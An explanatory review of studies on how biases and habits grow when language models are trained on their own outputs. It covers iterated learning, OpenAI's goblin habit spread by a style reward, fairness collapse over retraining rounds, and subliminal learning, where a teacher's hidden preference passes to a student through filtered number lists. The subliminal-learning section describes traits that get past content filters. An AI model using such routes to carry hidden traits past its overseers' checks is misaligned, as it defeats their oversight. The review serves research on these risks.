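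When each learner picks the most likely language, a slight preference grows into a strong one. Over a wide range, the strength of the initial preference doesn't affect the end point, which depends on how ambiguous and noisy the data are. Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual way of training neural networks can resemble picking the most likely hypothesis, so language models may behave more like these learners. But *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, and that a chain of them may forget the original data instead of settling on a sensible prior.

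### Iterated learning in language models

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues apply the theory to models that learn from their own outputs. They add a step in which a task or filter rules out some hypotheses. They prove that if each learner then picks the most likely remaining hypothesis, the chain settles on a single one. That hypothesis is a peak of the prior among those the filter allows, though not necessarily the highest.

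In one of their experiments, models learned only from examples in the prompt. A model read 20 acronyms with the words they stood for, wrote 20 more, then read its own and wrote another 20, and so on. Language models tend to favour common words. When 20% of the first acronyms were common words, the share rose to 94%, and when 10% were, it rose to 44%. The researchers then passed only uncommon acronyms to the next step, which held the final share to between 22% and 50%. They write that this brought the share below its starting level, but in their figures it did so in only one of five conditions.

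The effect of an irrelevant hint can also grow. In another experiment, models had to work out which objects switched on a light. The researchers named one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. This made the models favour rules in which the screen did not switch on the light, and the preference grew as they learned from their own examples. It grew more easily when the examples gave weaker evidence about the true rule.

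Ren and colleagues also tested a retraining loop. Llama-2-7B wrote several answers to each prompt, another model ranked them by helpfulness, and training favoured the best answer over the worst. The answers kept getting longer. They grew more slowly when the ranking instructions asked for concise answers, so at least part of the growth probably came from the ranking rather than from Llama-2-7B's prior.

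Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested the theory more closely in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. They trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten rounds on 50,000 generated passages per round. Every round started from the original weights, so habits could pass from one model to the next only through the text. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score rose to 0.47 by round 3, then fell to 0.31 by round 10.

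Guo and colleagues attribute the early rise to the models' preference for regular patterns, and the later fall to the models having no need to communicate. The score held up when they kept the 70% of passages that did best on tests such as answering questions from the text, but not when they kept a random 70%. The preference for regular patterns may not be the only cause of the rise, because the researchers usually sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and discarded unlikely tokens, which by itself favours common forms.

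### ChatGPT's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that grew in ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI was not especially alarmed until mentions of these creatures increased again with GPT-5.4.

The company then noticed that many of the mentions came from users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style with instructions to use language playfully. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as other ChatGPT responses.

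The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit spread to other responses. When mentions increased with the instructions, they also increased without them, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate doubled from 20 to 40 mentions per 1,000 responses with the instructions, it might double from 0.3 to 0.6 without them.

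The habit could also spread through reused outputs. The reward led the model to mention creatures more often in training, and developers used some of the text it wrote there for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that its models overused the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon".

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did outside the Nerdy style.

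As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. This suppresses the habit only while the instruction is in the context.

The evidence that the reward contributed to the habit is much stronger than the evidence that reused outputs did. OpenAI measured how often the reward favoured creatures and tracked the habit's spread during training. It reports neither the share of fine-tuning examples that contained creature words nor a comparison with a model trained without those examples. The increase in GPT-5.5 is consistent with reuse, but that model may also have been trained with the faulty reward. OpenAI could separate the two effects by removing the reward and training the same model with and without the creature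 examples.

This case is not "model collapse", because model collapse begins with the loss of rare content, and here a rare word became common. OpenAI also reports no general loss of variety or quality. Sampling error did not cause the change, since the reward would have favoured goblins however much data the model produced.

### Social bias over five rounds

Stereotypes can also change over rounds of training. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion weights, on 27,752 biographies of people in 28 professions. They then had it write new biographies and trained on those for five rounds. In each round, they tested the model on real biographies by asking it to choose between the person's profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The gap in the table is a type of average, across professions,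 of the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies.

| How the model wrote biographies | Weights at the start of each round | Gap before generated text | Highest gap | Gap after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By continuing real openings | From the previous round | 13.2 points | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| From three real examples | From the previous round | 13.2 points | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| By continuing real openings | Reset | 13.2 points | 18.3 | 17.9 |
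| From three real examples | Reset | 13.2 points | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap grew in all four versions, but in one it later fell almost to where it had started. This fall may reflect a loss of ability rather than bias, since a model that only guesses has no gap. Over the same rounds, the model's accuracy in choosing professions dropped from 80% to 72%. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, fell from 42% to 25%, which is what guessing would give.

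The gap between women's and men's biographies grew in some professions and changed less regularly in others. In the first version in the table, the model's advantage on women's biographies grew from 9 to 43 points for nurses, and its advantage on men's biographies grew from 21 to 49 points for attorneys. For people who worked as models, the gap switched direction twice. On a separate test in the same version, the model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 58% of cases at the start and 56% at the end.

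Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. Their clearest evidence is the third version, where the first round raised the gap from 13.2 to 17.5 points while the MMLU score stayed the same. They also cite improving perplexity, but they measured it on each round's own training text. When that text is generated, the measurement does not show how well the model still predicts human writing. The gap in the third version also moved up and down by as much as four points between rounds, so small changes are hard to interpret.

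### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering out every mention of a habit may not stop a model from passing it on. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can acquire another model's preference from seemingly unrelated data, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They use software to discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. They then train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining replies without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat".

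Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights. They also gave a mathematical argument for why a shared starting point matters, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. A simplified version goes as follows. Teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's output, its weights change by

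η · JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this change and the teacher's change is

Δ · (η · JᵀJΔ) = η · |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction, even if the input is a list of numbers. If Δ was a training step that made the teacher more likely to name cats, the student's step will also make it more likely to name cats, or leave its answer unchanged. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the overlap between its step and the teacher's can be negative. The argument applies only to small steps and doesn't predict the size of the effect.

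*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a simple example in which a network learns to recognise handwritten digits. The network also has extra outputs that its training ignores. A second network with the same starting weights then trains on random noise, copying only the first network's extra outputs, and still learns something about recognising digits.

Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is in language models. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the addition can be. They found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they called it an artifact of LoRA. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student trained with Qwen's default system message mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that message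 and 13% without it, compared with 9% before training.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) later tuned the size of the training steps separately for each rank. The peak at middle ranks disappeared, and transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trainable. With far more sequences, training all the weights also transferred the preference, so the effect does not depend on LoRA.

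Transfer was also stronger when Feng and colleagues penalised large changes to the weights. They suggest that such penalties favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference may be a simple way to reproduce its numbers. Developers therefore can't assume that limiting how much a model changes will stop it from picking up hidden traits.

Tang and colleagues used small Pythia-160M models to test whether the teacher and student must share a base model. They compared the students with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did, and the typical increase among those students.

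| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer occurred even between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures, so the models do not need to share a base. Transfer is much stronger when they do, however. Models in successive rounds of retraining often share a base, because developers may train a model on its own output or restart from the same base each round.

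It is less clear which property of the numbers carries the preference. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. So in some models, much of the signal comes from how often the teacher uses each number. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal. Those experiments used chat models and changed the data in different ways, which may explain why the results differ.

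The preference may correspond to a single direction in the model's internal vectors. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that removing this direction while the teacher wrote the training data eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Adding the direction to a model that had not been given the instruction produced some transfer.

A teacher model can pass on more than a single preference through unrelated data. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also came to prefer things similar to the teacher's favourite, such as related animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters wrote answers to ordinary instructions. A student trained on those answers became 16.8 percentage points more accurate at counting letters, while a control student did not improve on its original accuracy of 26.6%.

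Text that passes a filter may still contain recognisable traces of a trait. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher model with a preference answered ordinary questions, and software removed any answer that mentioned the preference. The preference still passed to other kinds of model. Later work found, however, that people and AI judges could often detect it in the remaining text.

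OpenAI's filter for creature words could have a similar weakness, although nobody has shown that the goblin habit spread this way. The number experiments use a teacher with a deliberately strong preference and usually test only one round of transfer. Whether a weak habit would grow over many rounds depends on how much of it each student picks up. If each student picks up less than its teacher had, the habit fades unless something else strengthens it.

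### Training on text about AI systems

Training data also contains descriptions of AI systems, some of them written by earlier models. To test whether such text changes a model's behaviour, Tice and colleagues in 2026 trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on varying amounts of it. Adding generated documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse in tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

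Tang and colleagues found that a model can also adopt a preference from text about people. They trained teacher models on generated documents that said people love a particular animal most, and the teachers came to favour that animal too. Student models then wrote their own text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, and they picked up the same preference.

First-person statements in the documents gave the teacher a stronger preference than third-person statements did, but they gave its students a weaker one. Developers who measure only how strongly a model shows a trait could therefore misjudge how much of it the next model will learn.
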